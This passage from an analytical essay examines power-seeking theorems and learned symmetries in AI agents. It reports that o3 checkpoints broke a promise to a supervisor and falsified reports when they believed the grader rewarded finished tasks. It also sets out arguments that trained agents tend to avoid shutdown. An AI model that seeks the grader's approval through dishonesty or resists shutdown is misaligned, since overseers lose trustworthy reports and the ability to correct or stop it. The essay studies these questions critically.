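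The random chooser satisfies the definition trivially, because it never favors death and so there is nothing to retarget. Calling it "retargetable" is misleading, since it ignores the utilities and nobody can steer it. The stubborn chooser in the last row also ignores the utilities, but it isn't retargetable, because it chooses death under every permutation. The definition therefore excludes procedures that favor A whatever the parameter, but it doesn't require that anyone can direct the procedure toward a chosen goal. Choosing an outcome at random also differs from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first to driving to a randomly chosen destination and the second to turning the steering wheel randomly.

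The theorem also does not depend on how strongly a procedure favors B. In the lever game, the slightly better lever won in only 50.5 percent of runs, but swapping the rewards still counts as retargeting. So a large majority of reward functions could favor survival in this sense while barely changing the probability that any particular agent survives.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the theorem with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects treasure. Rewards are so rare that the game is known to be hard for learning algorithms. The agent starts in a room that contains a key, and it needs the key to leave. The main question is whether training tends to produce agents that leave this room.

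They start with a simpler question, the agent's opening move. There are five moves, and A contains only "down". A simple learner has 100 trials. It usually repeats the best move it has found, but with probability ε it tries another at random. Each move always gives the same reward, so the learner needs to try the best one only once. The chance that it finds the best move is at least

1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰.

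From this, Turner and Tadepalli prove that the learner is fourfold retargetable away from "down". The proof requires enough exploration. The bound is 92 percent for ε = 0.1 but 22 percent for ε = 0.01, which is too low for the argument to work. We can also infer little from this result about survival. If "down" is the only move that avoids death, a procedure that is retargetable over moves tends to die, but it tends to live if it is retargetable over final outcomes instead.

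They next consider an agent that perfectly maximizes a reward for whatever is on the screen at step 1,000. They prove that if n times as many final screens require leaving the room as don't, then in every orbit at least n times as many reward functions favor leaving as favor staying. They don't count the screens, but they argue convincingly that leaving allows far more combinations of items, scores and rooms.

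A more realistic reward function gives a fixed weight to each key, sword, torch and amulet the agent holds at the end. An agent that stays can finish with a key or with nothing, while one that leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Swapping the key's weight with each of the other three gives three permutations, and Turner and Tadepalli prove that a perfect maximizer favors leaving by at least three to one.

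Turner and Tadepalli's claims about real learning algorithms are less rigorous. DQN, a 2015 algorithm that learned to play many Atari games, scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. They infer from this published score that it never picked up the key. If so, it never received a reward for any item, so its training would have gone the same way however the items were weighted. It would have stayed in the first room every time, like the stubborn chooser. The inference is reasonable, but they did not check it by training DQN with different reward weights.

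They then imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, where it can find a sword. If the agent stays in the first room, they argue, it must value a key more than a sword, so swapping the two weights would make it leave. But they also say the agent can finish with both items. If all the weights are positive, having both is worth more than having only the key, so a reliable maximizer would always leave, even without the swap. The swap matters only for an algorithm that sometimes fails to maximize, and they have no proof that it would make such an algorithm leave.

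Go-Explore, which solved the game, records places it has reached and returns to them to explore further. Turner and Tadepalli think it is "probably" good enough at exploring to be retargetable, but they don't prove or test this. They speculate that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced training will therefore produce power-seeking agents under most reward functions. DQN supports part of this, since a network that starts with no knowledge of the game can't learn to pursue rewards it never finds. But an algorithm that does find them still might not respond to every permutation as the theorem requires.

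A reward function that is zero everywhere is an exception for every algorithm, because permuting it changes nothing. An agent trained on it will probably stay in the first room by default, and no permutation can retarget the agent. Turner and Tadepalli exclude this reward function from their analysis of learning algorithms.

### Rewards that a designer could write

The second condition, that permuted parameters stay within the set under consideration, is easy to meet if we consider every possible reward function. But designers reward a few observable features, such as points or items, rather than giving each of a million screens its own number. In an earlier post, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, Turner acknowledges that permuted versions of such a reward function "need not respect the featurization". Suppose an agent earns one point per key. If we swap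 the rewards of one screen that shows a key and one that doesn't, no choice of item weights will reproduce the result. Four item weights have at most 24 permutations, far fewer than the rewards for a million screens can have.

We can permute the feature weights instead, as in the key and sword example. Turner gives a sufficient condition for a symmetry among states to carry over to features. Swapping states and then reading off their features has to give the same result as reading off the features and then swapping those. If F(s) is the list of features of state s, φ permutes states and ψ permutes features, then

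F(φ·s) = ψ·F(s).

F has to be equivariant. Suppose an agent can go left to a triangle or right to a circle or a star, and its reward depends only on the shape. Swapping the triangle with either of the other shapes swaps two features. Going right is therefore best for two thirds of the ways to assign three different weights to the features.

In another of Turner's examples, the reward is ax + by, where x and y are the agent's coordinates. Going left leads to (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), and going right leads to (1, 0) and (1, 1). Exchanging x and y doesn't turn one side into the other, even though they look like mirror images. If a = b = −1, the agent can get 2 on the left and at most −1 on the right. Exchanging the two equal weights leaves the reward function unchanged, so going left is optimal for the entire orbit.

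The choice of features, like the choice of states, can remove the advantage of survival. If the only features are "alive" and "dead", neither is favored. Permuting the weights also doesn't change their signs, so if a strategy game gives only negative weights to the resources an agent holds at the end, the agent has reason to throw them away under every permutation. We therefore need to know which features designers use, and which weights they might give them, to find out what most practical reward functions favor.

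### Goals compatible with training

An agent may also learn a goal that differs from its reward function but leads to the same behavior in training. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) therefore permutes the goals an agent might have learned.

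"Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents" defines the "training-compatible goal set" as every reward function under which the trained agent's action in each training state is the best one. The paper assumes that the agent learns a goal from this set and then enters a new situation where it can shut down but can't return to any state it saw in training. It also assumes that all rewards are zero or positive and that the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once.

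Suppose the agent can instead reach a room in k steps and stay there. The discounted number of times it collects the room's reward, counted from the next step, is

V = γ^(k−1)/(1 − γ).

Let r be the reward for shutdown and c the reward for the room. If the agent strictly prefers shutdown, then r is positive and at least V·c. Swapping the two rewards makes staying in the room worth at least V·r and shutdown worth only c. If V is greater than 1, then

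V·r > r ≥ V·c ≥ c,

so the agent now avoids shutdown. With γ = 0.9, this works for rooms up to 22 steps away, and with γ = 0.99 for rooms up to 459 steps away. Each room provides a different swap, so n rooms make the agent n-fold retargetable. With 99 rooms, at least 99 percent of each orbit favors avoiding shutdown, ties aside.

The permuted goals also have to remain compatible with training. Krakovna and Kramar argue that they are, because rewards in unseen states don't change what the agent received in training. But their definition requires the agent's action to be the best of all available actions, including those it never took. Suppose the agent walked past a closed door throughout training. If a permutation puts a huge reward behind the door, walking past it is no longer optimal, so the permuted goal isn't compatible. The argument is secure only for unseen states that the agent couldn't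 have reached from its training states.

The assumption about positive rewards is also essential. Suppose the agent can shut down or move at once to one of two rooms and stay there, with γ = 0.9. If the three rewards are −1, −2 and −3, shutdown gives a discounted return of at least −3 and staying in a room gives at most −10, so shutdown is optimal for all six ways of assigning the rewards.

Krakovna and Kramar also assume that training selects a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set, and they call for work on how realistic their assumptions are. CoinRun gives reason to doubt that selection is uniform. If rewards in unseen states were arbitrary, we would have no particular reason to expect the agent to keep heading for the end of the level, as it did. It apparently extended a simple pattern from training to the new levels.

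### Turner's objection to his own work

In May 2023, Turner added a note to *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, in which he called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". His reason was that real policies aren't optimal and reward functions aren't goals. Training usually uses reward to calculate how to change the network's weights, so the resulting agent need not care about reward, or about whatever the designer meant to reward.

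This means that "most agents will want to survive" doesn't follow from "most reward functions favor survival". Turner exempts his paper with Tadepalli, which he says treats reward functions more realistically. Turner and Tadepalli had already warned that they were using "reward function" loosely for a trained agent's goals. Their theorem doesn't assume that the agent wants reward, only that its behavior varies with the training reward in the way the three conditions describe.

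Extending the theorem to training procedures makes it harder to apply, because retargetability is a property of the training process and not of the trained policy whose power-seeking we want to predict. Testing for retargetability directly would require training agents repeatedly with permuted reward functions and estimating how often each outcome occurs. A single trained agent isn't enough to estimate these frequencies, and repeatedly training a large model would be enormously expensive.

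### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Changing what a trained model believes about its reward takes less compute than retraining it with a different reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) does this with language models to measure how much their behavior depends on their beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. A model that tries to get a high score from the grader and one that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

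To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one style of computer code and a company leadership that prefers the opposite. For the other, they swapped the two preferences. The researchers then measured how often each copy used the first style. The gap is

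(rate when the grader prefers it) − (rate when the leadership prefers it).

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader. The researchers described preferences in documents because a model might disbelieve a preference stated in its prompt or recognize the prompt as a test. They described two opposing preferences because an earlier version with only one had failed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want that style too.

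They checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, it identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

The main experiment used four checkpoints, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other authorities, on average over 14 sets of coding tasks. Preferences among the other authorities changed much less. The trend toward the grader was strong on some tasks and mixed on others.

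The researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but can complete the work only by breaking the promise. The documents described either a grader that rewards finished tasks and a leadership that wants honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants finished tasks. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

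| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finished tasks | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. The early checkpoint broke its promise much less often after either set of documents than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents drew attention to honesty in general, which is one reason to rely on the gap between the two rates rather than on either rate alone.

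Swapping two preferences is a permutation, so we can compare these results with the definition of retargetability. The late checkpoint usually keeps its promise under one belief and usually breaks it under the other, so the swap retargets it from keeping the promise to breaking it. The early checkpoint usually keeps its promise under both beliefs, so the swap doesn't retarget it. In this narrow sense, the model became retargetable during training.

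However, the swap works in the other direction too. One belief favors each outcome, so Theorem 3.6 gives a ratio of one to one and predicts no general tendency toward dishonesty. A larger ratio would require several permutations that all lead from honesty to dishonesty, and the experiment has only one. The experiment also permutes beliefs after training, not the rewards used in training, so it can't establish how o3 would have behaved if trained with a different reward function. The honesty tests didn't involve shutdown.

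Turner is right that reward need not become an agent's goal, but the late checkpoint's behavior depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. This doesn't show what the model ultimately wants. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect some other aim. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations similar to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks.

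## Whether learned policies keep the symmetries of their tasks

A trained system can be symmetric even if nothing in its architecture guarantees it. To test for symmetry, researchers transform an input, run the system on it, and compare the result with the transformed version of the original output. If the system is exactly equivariant, the two match. The average difference over many inputs and transformations is the system's equivariance error.

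### Measuring the error

For a policy π, one suitable formula is

error(π) = average over states s and transformations g of ½·Σ |π(g·a | g·s) − π(a | s)|,

where the sum runs over all actions a. The term for each state lies between 0 and 1. It is the share of probability that would have to move between actions to make the two responses match.

Suppose a policy in the five-cell corridor steps left with probability 0.9 from cell 2, 0.8 from cell 3 and 0.3 from cell 4. To mirror its behavior at cell 2, it would have to step right from cell 4 with probability 0.9, but it does so with probability 0.7. The error at each of these two cells is therefore 0.2. Cell 3 is its own mirror image, so the error there is the difference between the probabilities of stepping left (0.8) and right (0.2), which is 0.6. The average over the three cells is about 0.33.

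An optimal policy that steps left from cells 2 and 3 and right from cell 4 has errors of 0, 1 and 0, so its average is 0.33 too. A policy that moves left or right with equal probability in every cell has an error of zero, although it takes more steps than necessary. The average can't distinguish a suboptimal policy from an optimal one that breaks a tie, so we also need to know where the errors occur.

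For models that predict physical quantities, *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) measures how much the output differs from its own symmetric part. This equivariance error is the same for every orientation of an input, and it doesn't change if any exactly equivariant function is added to the model. A model that predicts every energy 100 units too high therefore has the same equivariance error as an otherwise identical model without that mistake.

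These measures require knowing how the output should transform, which is often unclear for a network's inner layers. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) avoids this requirement by measuring how much information a layer's representation of an input gives about its representation of the transformed input. If each representation fully determines the other, some invertible rule connects them, as equivariance requires.

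### Image classifiers

Convolutional networks share weights across positions, so one might expect them to handle shifted images more consistently than vision transformers, which lack this constraint. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, tested this on 410 trained image classifiers. They used a measure for transformations that come in arbitrarily small steps:

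Lie derivative = rate of change of g⁻¹·f(g·x) as g starts to move away from "do nothing".

If shifting a picture by a tenth of a pixel lowers a classifier's score for "dog" from 5.00 to 4.98, the score's derivative with respect to the shift is about −0.2 per pixel. An invariant classifier would have a derivative of zero. Gruver and colleagues squared the derivative, divided the square by the number of outputs and averaged the result over many images.

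Among 410 classifiers, the more accurate ones had smaller errors under shifts, rotations and shears. At the same accuracy, convolutional networks and transformers did not differ significantly in their errors. Larger models, more data and better training reduced these errors more than an architectural change designed to reduce them. Because the models differed in many ways at once, the correlation doesn't establish that symmetry made them more accurate.

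Convolutional networks lose much of their symmetry through aliasing, in which a pattern too fine for the pixel grid appears as a false, coarser one. For example, if a wave repeats seven times across a row of eight pixels, the pixels show a wave that repeats only once. Moving the real wave right by one hundredth of the row's width moves the false one left by seven hundredths. Shrinking an image inside a network can cause aliasing, and so can the nonlinear functions in every common architecture.

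Gruver and colleagues also fine-tuned a large vision transformer on handwritten digits rotated to every angle. It misclassified 1.14 percent of test digits, half the rate of Cohen and Welling's 2016 network. But the best network with built-in rotation symmetry misclassified 0.68 percent.

*Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) examines how networks learn such symmetries by dividing a network's weights into a part that respects the symmetry and a part that breaks it. For a broad class of networks close to exact equivariance, the error is roughly proportional to the square of the symmetry-breaking part, so halving that part cuts the error to about a quarter. The gradient that pushes the network toward symmetry also weakens as the symmetry-breaking part shrinks.

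### Ensembles and their members

A small average error can also come from averaging over networks. In an experiment by Gerken and Kessel, fully connected networks learned to predict the energy of a 5-by-5 grid of magnetic spins, which stays the same when the grid is rotated by a quarter turn. The training data included all four orientations of every grid. On inputs very unlike the training data, a single network's predictions for the four orientations typically varied by 82 percent of an average energy. The averaged prediction of large ensembles of wide networks varied by only about 0.8 percent.

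The effect was smaller for image classifiers. Gerken and Kessel trained networks on photographs of clothing in 16 orientations and tested them on handwritten digits. On average, a single network gave the unrotated digit's label to 12.77 of the 16 orientations, compared with 15.24 for an ensemble of 100. A network with built-in rotation symmetry scored 15.08 rather than 16 because rotating a pixel grid by 22.5 degrees requires interpolation, which slightly breaks the symmetry.

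### Agents that invent their own conventions

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They exchange hints about color and rank, and score up to 25 points by playing each color's cards in order. Permuting the five colors leaves the rules unchanged, and *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) uses all 120 permutations as the game's symmetries. Good players still need conventions. For example, they could agree that a hint about red means "play your first card", although a hint about blue would work equally well.

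Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with each of several methods, using four network designs and three random seeds per design. The agents learned by self-play, in which one policy controls both players. The researchers then tested cross-play by pairing agents that had trained separately. Standard agents averaged 23.97 points in self-play but 2.52 in cross-play. In one failed pairing, an agent hinted at the fifth color to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

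Other-Play changes what the agents maximize. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the expected score when the two players use policies π₁ and π₂. Self-play maximizes J(π₁, π₂) itself, but Other-Play maximizes

average over symmetries φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)),

where φ(π₂) is the second player's policy with its observations and actions relabeled by φ. In practice, the program shuffles the colors separately for each player in every training game. If an agent relies on a special meaning for red, the convention fails, because its partner sees red as some other color.

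Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a ten-lever version of the lever game. Matching on any of nine levers gives a reward of 1, and matching on the tenth gives 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, so two agents trained separately match about one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. Agents trained with Other-Play choose the 0.9 lever, the only one that can't be swapped with another without changing the rewards, and a new partner trained the same way chooses it too.

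In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues also tried an auxiliary task, in which the agent learns to predict whether each of its own cards is playable:

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With the auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play barely lowered scores in self-play. Twenty members of a board game club also each played one game with the paper's best Other-Play agent and one with a published self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. Across the 20 decks compared, the Other-Play agent scored higher on 15, tied on two and scored lower on three.

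Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, and it removes only conventions that break them. One agent learned to use a hint about any color to mean "play your fifth card". Permuting the colors leaves this rule unchanged, but a new partner has no reason to know it. A low cross-play score can therefore reflect conventions like this one as well as broken color symmetry.

### Broader symmetries and more random training

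In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) dealt with such conventions by widening the set of transformations to include relabelings of observations and actions that turn the best policies into equally good ones, even if they change the environment's rules. Their standard Hanabi agents scored 24.04 in self-play and 4.02 in cross-play. Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 8.61 with all 120 color permutations and to 21.64 with 11 learned transformations of the broader kind.

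Repairing a policy after training was much less effective. Averaging each standard agent's policy over the color permutations makes it exactly symmetric, but the median cross-play score rose only from 0.12 to 0.14. In the cooking game Overcooked V2, the broader method raised the cross-play score from 6.74 to 15.8 but lowered the self-play score from 162 to 28.

Rewarding agents more for random choices during training was simpler and worked better in Hanabi. Many reinforcement learning methods add a small bonus for entropy, the randomness of the agent's choices, to keep it exploring. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, made the bonus much larger than usual. After training, they had each agent always take its most probable action. Increasing the bonus's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 raised two-player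 cross-play scores from 15.45 to 24.45, while self-play scores barely changed, from 24.51 to 24.48. With four players, the larger bonus raised cross-play scores from 0.31 to 24.10.

Forkel and colleagues also proved that, when the bonus is above some threshold, training reaches the same policy from every starting point and that this policy has all the symmetries of the task. The proof assumes exact gradients, infinitely small steps and separate parameters for every possible history, so it doesn't strictly cover neural networks. The experiments are still consistent with the result. The usual procedure treats the colors alike whether the bonus is small or large, but only the large bonus reliably makes separately trained agents compatible.

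This method can also settle on the wrong symmetric policy. Forkel and colleagues use a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. Alice can turn a light on or off without losing points, give up some points to show Bob the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Bob gains 10 points if he guesses right and loses 10 if he guesses wrong, or he can decline to guess and take 1 point. In self-play, agents can earn 10 points with either "on means cat" or "on means dog", but players with opposite conventions lose 10. If the penalty for showing the animal is 3 points, the best symmetric policy is to show it, for a total of 7, and a large enough entropy bonus leads the agents to this policy. If the penalty is 8, showing the animal is still best, for a total of 2. But when the entropy bonus is large enough to remove the arbitrary conventions, Bob guesses so randomly that Alice does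 better by ending the game for 1 point.

Removing arbitrary conventions can also leave agents with no way to choose. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) points out that if several objects in a scene are interchangeable, symmetry can't determine which one the agents should agree on. Its method lets the agents use shared attention as an additional signal.

### Options in a different order

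If the order of a list carries no information, rearranging the list shouldn't change which item an agent picks. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) tests this by moving the correct answer through every position and checking whether the model still finds it. When the options are equally good, researchers instead count how often the model picks each position.

*Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested language-model agents that choose software tools. When two listings were identical, each of two small models chose the first more often than the second, by 72 percentage points. Swapping identical listings doesn't change the text, so an agent with no preference about order would choose each position half the time. By the formula above, a gap of 72 points is an equivariance error of 0.72. In exploratory trials with two neutral listings, OpenAI's models and DeepSeek picked the first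 position 80 to 97 percent of the time. Claude picked it 21 percent of the time, so it favored the second.

Order mattered much less when the listings differed in a way that affected the model's choice. In a list of five tools, DeepSeek and two OpenAI models picked the one with the most promotional description in every trial, wherever it appeared. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found a similar pattern in AI shopping agents, which chose the first product in 56.3 percent of 14,976 trials and in about 65 percent when the products were otherwise similar.

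For questions with clear answers, the effect can almost disappear. *Maya a1* (2026) rotated the answer options for Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model, on three classification tasks. The model changed its answer on 0.9, 2.4 and 0 percent of the items. These low rates are compatible with the 72-point gap between identical tools, because a slight preference for one position decides the outcome only when the alternatives are nearly tied. The slope in the corridor decided the outcome at cell 3 in the same way.

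Models have more trouble ignoring the order of options when the list is long. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models up to 160 options, and most models' answers clustered near the beginning. The clustering remained when the numbers attached to the options were reversed and their order was kept, so the models were responding mainly to position rather than to low numbers. With ten options per question, *CCD-Bench* (2025) found only a small effect across 17 models. In the largest case, 15.6 percent of an answer's selections came when it was listed first, compared with the 10 percent expected if position had no effect.

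*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports a song-choice experiment in which humans showed a stronger position bias than most of the language models.

### The same game under other names

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested a different symmetry, renaming, by giving language models a version of the cat-and-dog game in which showing the animal guarantees 5 points. Showing the animal is the best choice with an unknown partner because no convention exists in advance. Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, instead adopted "light on means cat", while GPT-5.2's response as Bob described the opposite convention as natural. Pairs of different models scored well below 5 on average.

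The researchers then renamed the signals "red light" and "blue light", and separately translated the whole description into German. Both changes altered the models' behavior even though the payoffs stayed the same. With colored lights, GPT models showed the animal more often and Qwen3-14B less often. Some other models' behavior was stable because they kept sending the same signal whichever animal they saw, which gave Bob no useful information.

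Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy didn't help. As Alice, GPT-5.2 had shown the animal about 75 percent of the time. After being told this, it did so about 5 percent of the time and otherwise always turned the light on, so Bob learned nothing from the light.

The newer models Hayler and colleagues tested were not consistently better. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 showed the animal more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol showed it far less often than GPT-5.2. Instructing the original models to avoid arbitrary conventions made them choose the safe option consistently. In other games, the same instruction sometimes stopped agents from forming conventions they needed.

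Labels that don't affect the payoff can even outweigh a difference in reward. In another game, one lever gave a reward of 1.01, slightly more than the others, and a big red arrow pointed to a different lever. Hayler and colleagues asked models to write programs that would play this game with programs from other models. In all six runs, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program that followed the arrow, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever with the higher reward. Either rule would work if every program used it, but mixing the two led to low scores.

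Symmetry between agents can also be a problem when they need to act differently. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) had copies of the same model play about 53,000 games with rotated action labels. When the copies needed to choose different actions, they tended to choose the same one. Two identical agents with identical information can't take different roles unless they choose randomly or something distinguishes them.

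### Data, architecture or chance

Retraining is the clearest way to find the source of an asymmetry. If its direction changes with the random seed and the average over many runs is symmetric, chance determined the direction. If the asymmetry persists on average, the experimenter can retrain on data with the imbalance removed or reversed. If the asymmetry then disappears or reverses, it came from the data. If it remains after the data are balanced, it came from the architecture or another part of the training procedure.

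The Hanabi agents had no outside dataset that could favor red over blue. Different seeds of the same program led to different conventions, which suggests that chance differences were amplified as the agents learned from their own games. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether differences in code make agents even less compatible. They trained Other-Play agents for the card game Yokai with 22 variants of the code and kept the 11 variants whose agents learned to play competently. Agents from the same variant but different seeds averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different variants averaged 4.85, so the differences in code did not measurably increase incompatibility.

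Changing the architecture can sometimes remove an asymmetry, as *Maya a1* found for lists of options. Its base model, Laya, changed 31.7 percent of its answers on one task when the options changed position. A derived model changed 2.4 percent, and an architectural change reduced this to zero. On another task, the same architectural change raised the rate from 0 to 1.7 percent.

The cause is harder to identify in large language models, because few people can retrain them. Some of their conventions probably come from human writing. Hayler and colleagues found that many of the models' programs ordered the animals and the signals, then paired them. Programs that put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off" matched "cat" with "light on". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and made the opposite match. In German the animals' alphabetical order reverses, because *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze*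 (cat). The source of the preference for the first or second tool is less clear. Claude's preference differed from that of the other models, so being a language model doesn't determine the direction, but the comparison doesn't show whether the difference came from data, architecture or chance.

### Symmetry on new inputs

A trained system can respect a symmetry on familiar inputs but break it on unfamiliar ones. Gruver and colleagues found larger equivariance errors on test images than on training images, and still larger errors on medical images unlike anything in the training set. Convolutional networks and transformers had similar gaps. According to *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, this happens because ordinary networks tend toward equivariance during training but aren't constrained to be equivariant. Architectures with guaranteed equivariance don't have this gap for the transformations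 they cover exactly.

An agent's unfamiliar inputs include situations that its own behavior prevents. In the cat-and-dog game, Forkel and colleagues found a range of entropy bonuses at which Alice always showed the animal and Bob always guessed correctly. Pairs of these agents earned the full 7 points, and their games showed no asymmetry. But when paired with agents that used the light, Bob treated "on" and "off" as signals for particular animals instead of declining to guess. He had kept an arbitrary convention for a situation that never arose with his usual partners.

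## From counting reward functions to predicting an agent

The theorems about permuted rewards count reward functions, but predicting an agent's behavior requires probabilities. Suppose 99 percent of the reward functions in every orbit favor survival. An agent whose reward function comes from one of these orbits has a 99 percent chance of favoring survival if all members of the orbit are equally likely, but if they aren't, the chance can be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Some orbits can be more likely than others without changing the 99 percent result, because the same majority holds in each one.

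### Reweighting an orbit

Let n members of an orbit favor survival for each member that favors shutdown, ignoring ties. Suppose that design and training make the members that favor shutdown k times as likely, on average, as those that favor survival. Then

P(shutdown) = k/(k + n).

With equal weights, k is 1 and the probability of shutdown is 1/(n + 1), the maximum share it can have under Theorem 3.6. Once k exceeds n, shutdown becomes the more probable outcome.

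| | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 3 | 25% | 77% | 97% | over 99.99% |
| n = 99 | 1% | 9% | 50% | 99.99% |
| n = 999,999 | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 50% |

The last row corresponds to Turner and Tadepalli's guess that one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately. A factor of a million is about 20 doublings, so 20 independent facts about what the designers want would cancel the million-to-one majority if each fact doubled the relative weight of the goals that accept shutdown.

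Training can also push k below 1. People build agents to get work done, and a shut-down agent does no work, so the goals that designers are likely to produce may favor survival even more than counting reward functions suggests. With n = 3, lowering k from 1 to 1/10 reduces the probability of shutdown from 25 percent to about 3 percent. The theorems don't limit k in either direction.

### Cubes, straws and rewards

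The usual defense of equal weights is the principle of indifference, under which we give possibilities the same probability if we have no reason to expect one more than another. But the result can depend on how we describe the possibilities. In the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's standard example, from *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one unit, and we want the probability that the next cube has a side of at most half a unit. If we spread the probability evenly over lengths, it is 1/2. But a cube with a side of 1/2 has a volume of 1/8, so if we spread the probability evenly over volumes, it is 1/8.

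In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), the physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to use symmetry to choose between such answers. He considered an old puzzle in which a line is drawn at random across a circle. The puzzle asks how often the part inside the circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits in the circle. Three natural ways of choosing the line give 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Jaynes pointed out that the puzzle doesn't specify the circle's size or position, so the right distribution of lines should look the same if the circle is slightly larger or slightly to one side. Only one distribution meets this requirement, and it gives 1/2. He and a colleague then threw broom straws at a circle on the floor, and 128 throws agreed well with that distribution.

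The corresponding requirement for the cubes is that the choice of units shouldn't matter. Intervals whose endpoints have the same ratio must then have equal probabilities, so a side between 1/4 and 1/2 is as likely as one between 1/2 and 1. Length and volume now agree, because doubling a side always multiplies the volume by eight. However, we can keep halving the side forever without reaching zero, so infinitely many intervals would need the same probability, and infinitely many equal probabilities can't add up to one. Jaynes's method therefore doesn't solve the factory puzzle, although it does solve the one about the straws.

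Reward functions on a finite list of states are easier in this respect, because symmetry under every permutation requires equal weights within each orbit, which is always possible. But the answer still depends on the list, as it did when four distinguishable shutdown states replaced one. Jaynes's reasoning also requires that the transformation change nothing we know about the problem, and permuting rewards usually fails this test. For example, a delivery robot might get a reward when a parcel reaches its address. One permutation moves this reward to the state in which the parcel is in a ditch. We know that someone chose the rewards to get parcels delivered, so we have no reason to treat the two reward functions alike. Equal weights would represent the beliefs of someone who knew the list of states but not what they meant.

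### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems for search, published by David Wolpert and William Macready in 1997, rely on the same kind of symmetry. They prove that all search methods that never look in the same place twice perform equally well on average over all possible problems. For example, if a prize is equally likely to be in any of three boxes, every order of opening them takes two attempts on average. But if one box has the prize half of the time and the other two each have it a quarter of the time, opening the likeliest box first takes 1.75 attempts on average and opening it last takes 2.25.

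Schumacher, Vose and Whitley later showed that the result holds for a smaller set of problems exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that it contains the entire orbit of every problem in it. Christian Igel and Marc Toussaint then allowed the problems to have different probabilities. They proved that the result holds exactly when all members of the same orbit are equally likely, which is also the condition that makes k equal to 1 in every orbit.

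Igel and Toussaint also calculated how rare closed sets are. Suppose each problem assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of eight points. There are 256 problems, and they form 2²⁵⁶ − 1 nonempty sets. Permutations preserve only the number of ones, so there are nine orbits. A closed set must be a union of whole orbits, so only 511 of the nonempty sets are closed, fewer than one in 10⁷⁴.

This calculation alone is weak evidence about practical problems, because it counts every set of problems equally, which is the kind of assumption it is meant to discredit. Igel and Toussaint have a better argument. In most practical problems, some points are neighbors, and neighbors tend to have similar values. Shuffling the values destroys this pattern, so a set of problems that limits how sharply values can change between neighbors is usually not closed under permutation. The rewards that people write have similar patterns.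 For example, moving a parcel one centimeter along the doorstep normally changes the reward very little.

### An agent acts on its own values

Thorstad makes a related objection about individual agents. In Turner and colleagues' small environment, he imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3, the two rooms on the left at 2, the two rooms on the right at 1, and everything else at 0. This agent shuts down, but if we swap the value of shutdown with that of one of the rooms, it goes toward that room instead. Since the agent maximizes the values it has, not the permuted ones, we can learn little about what it will do from the permutations alone.

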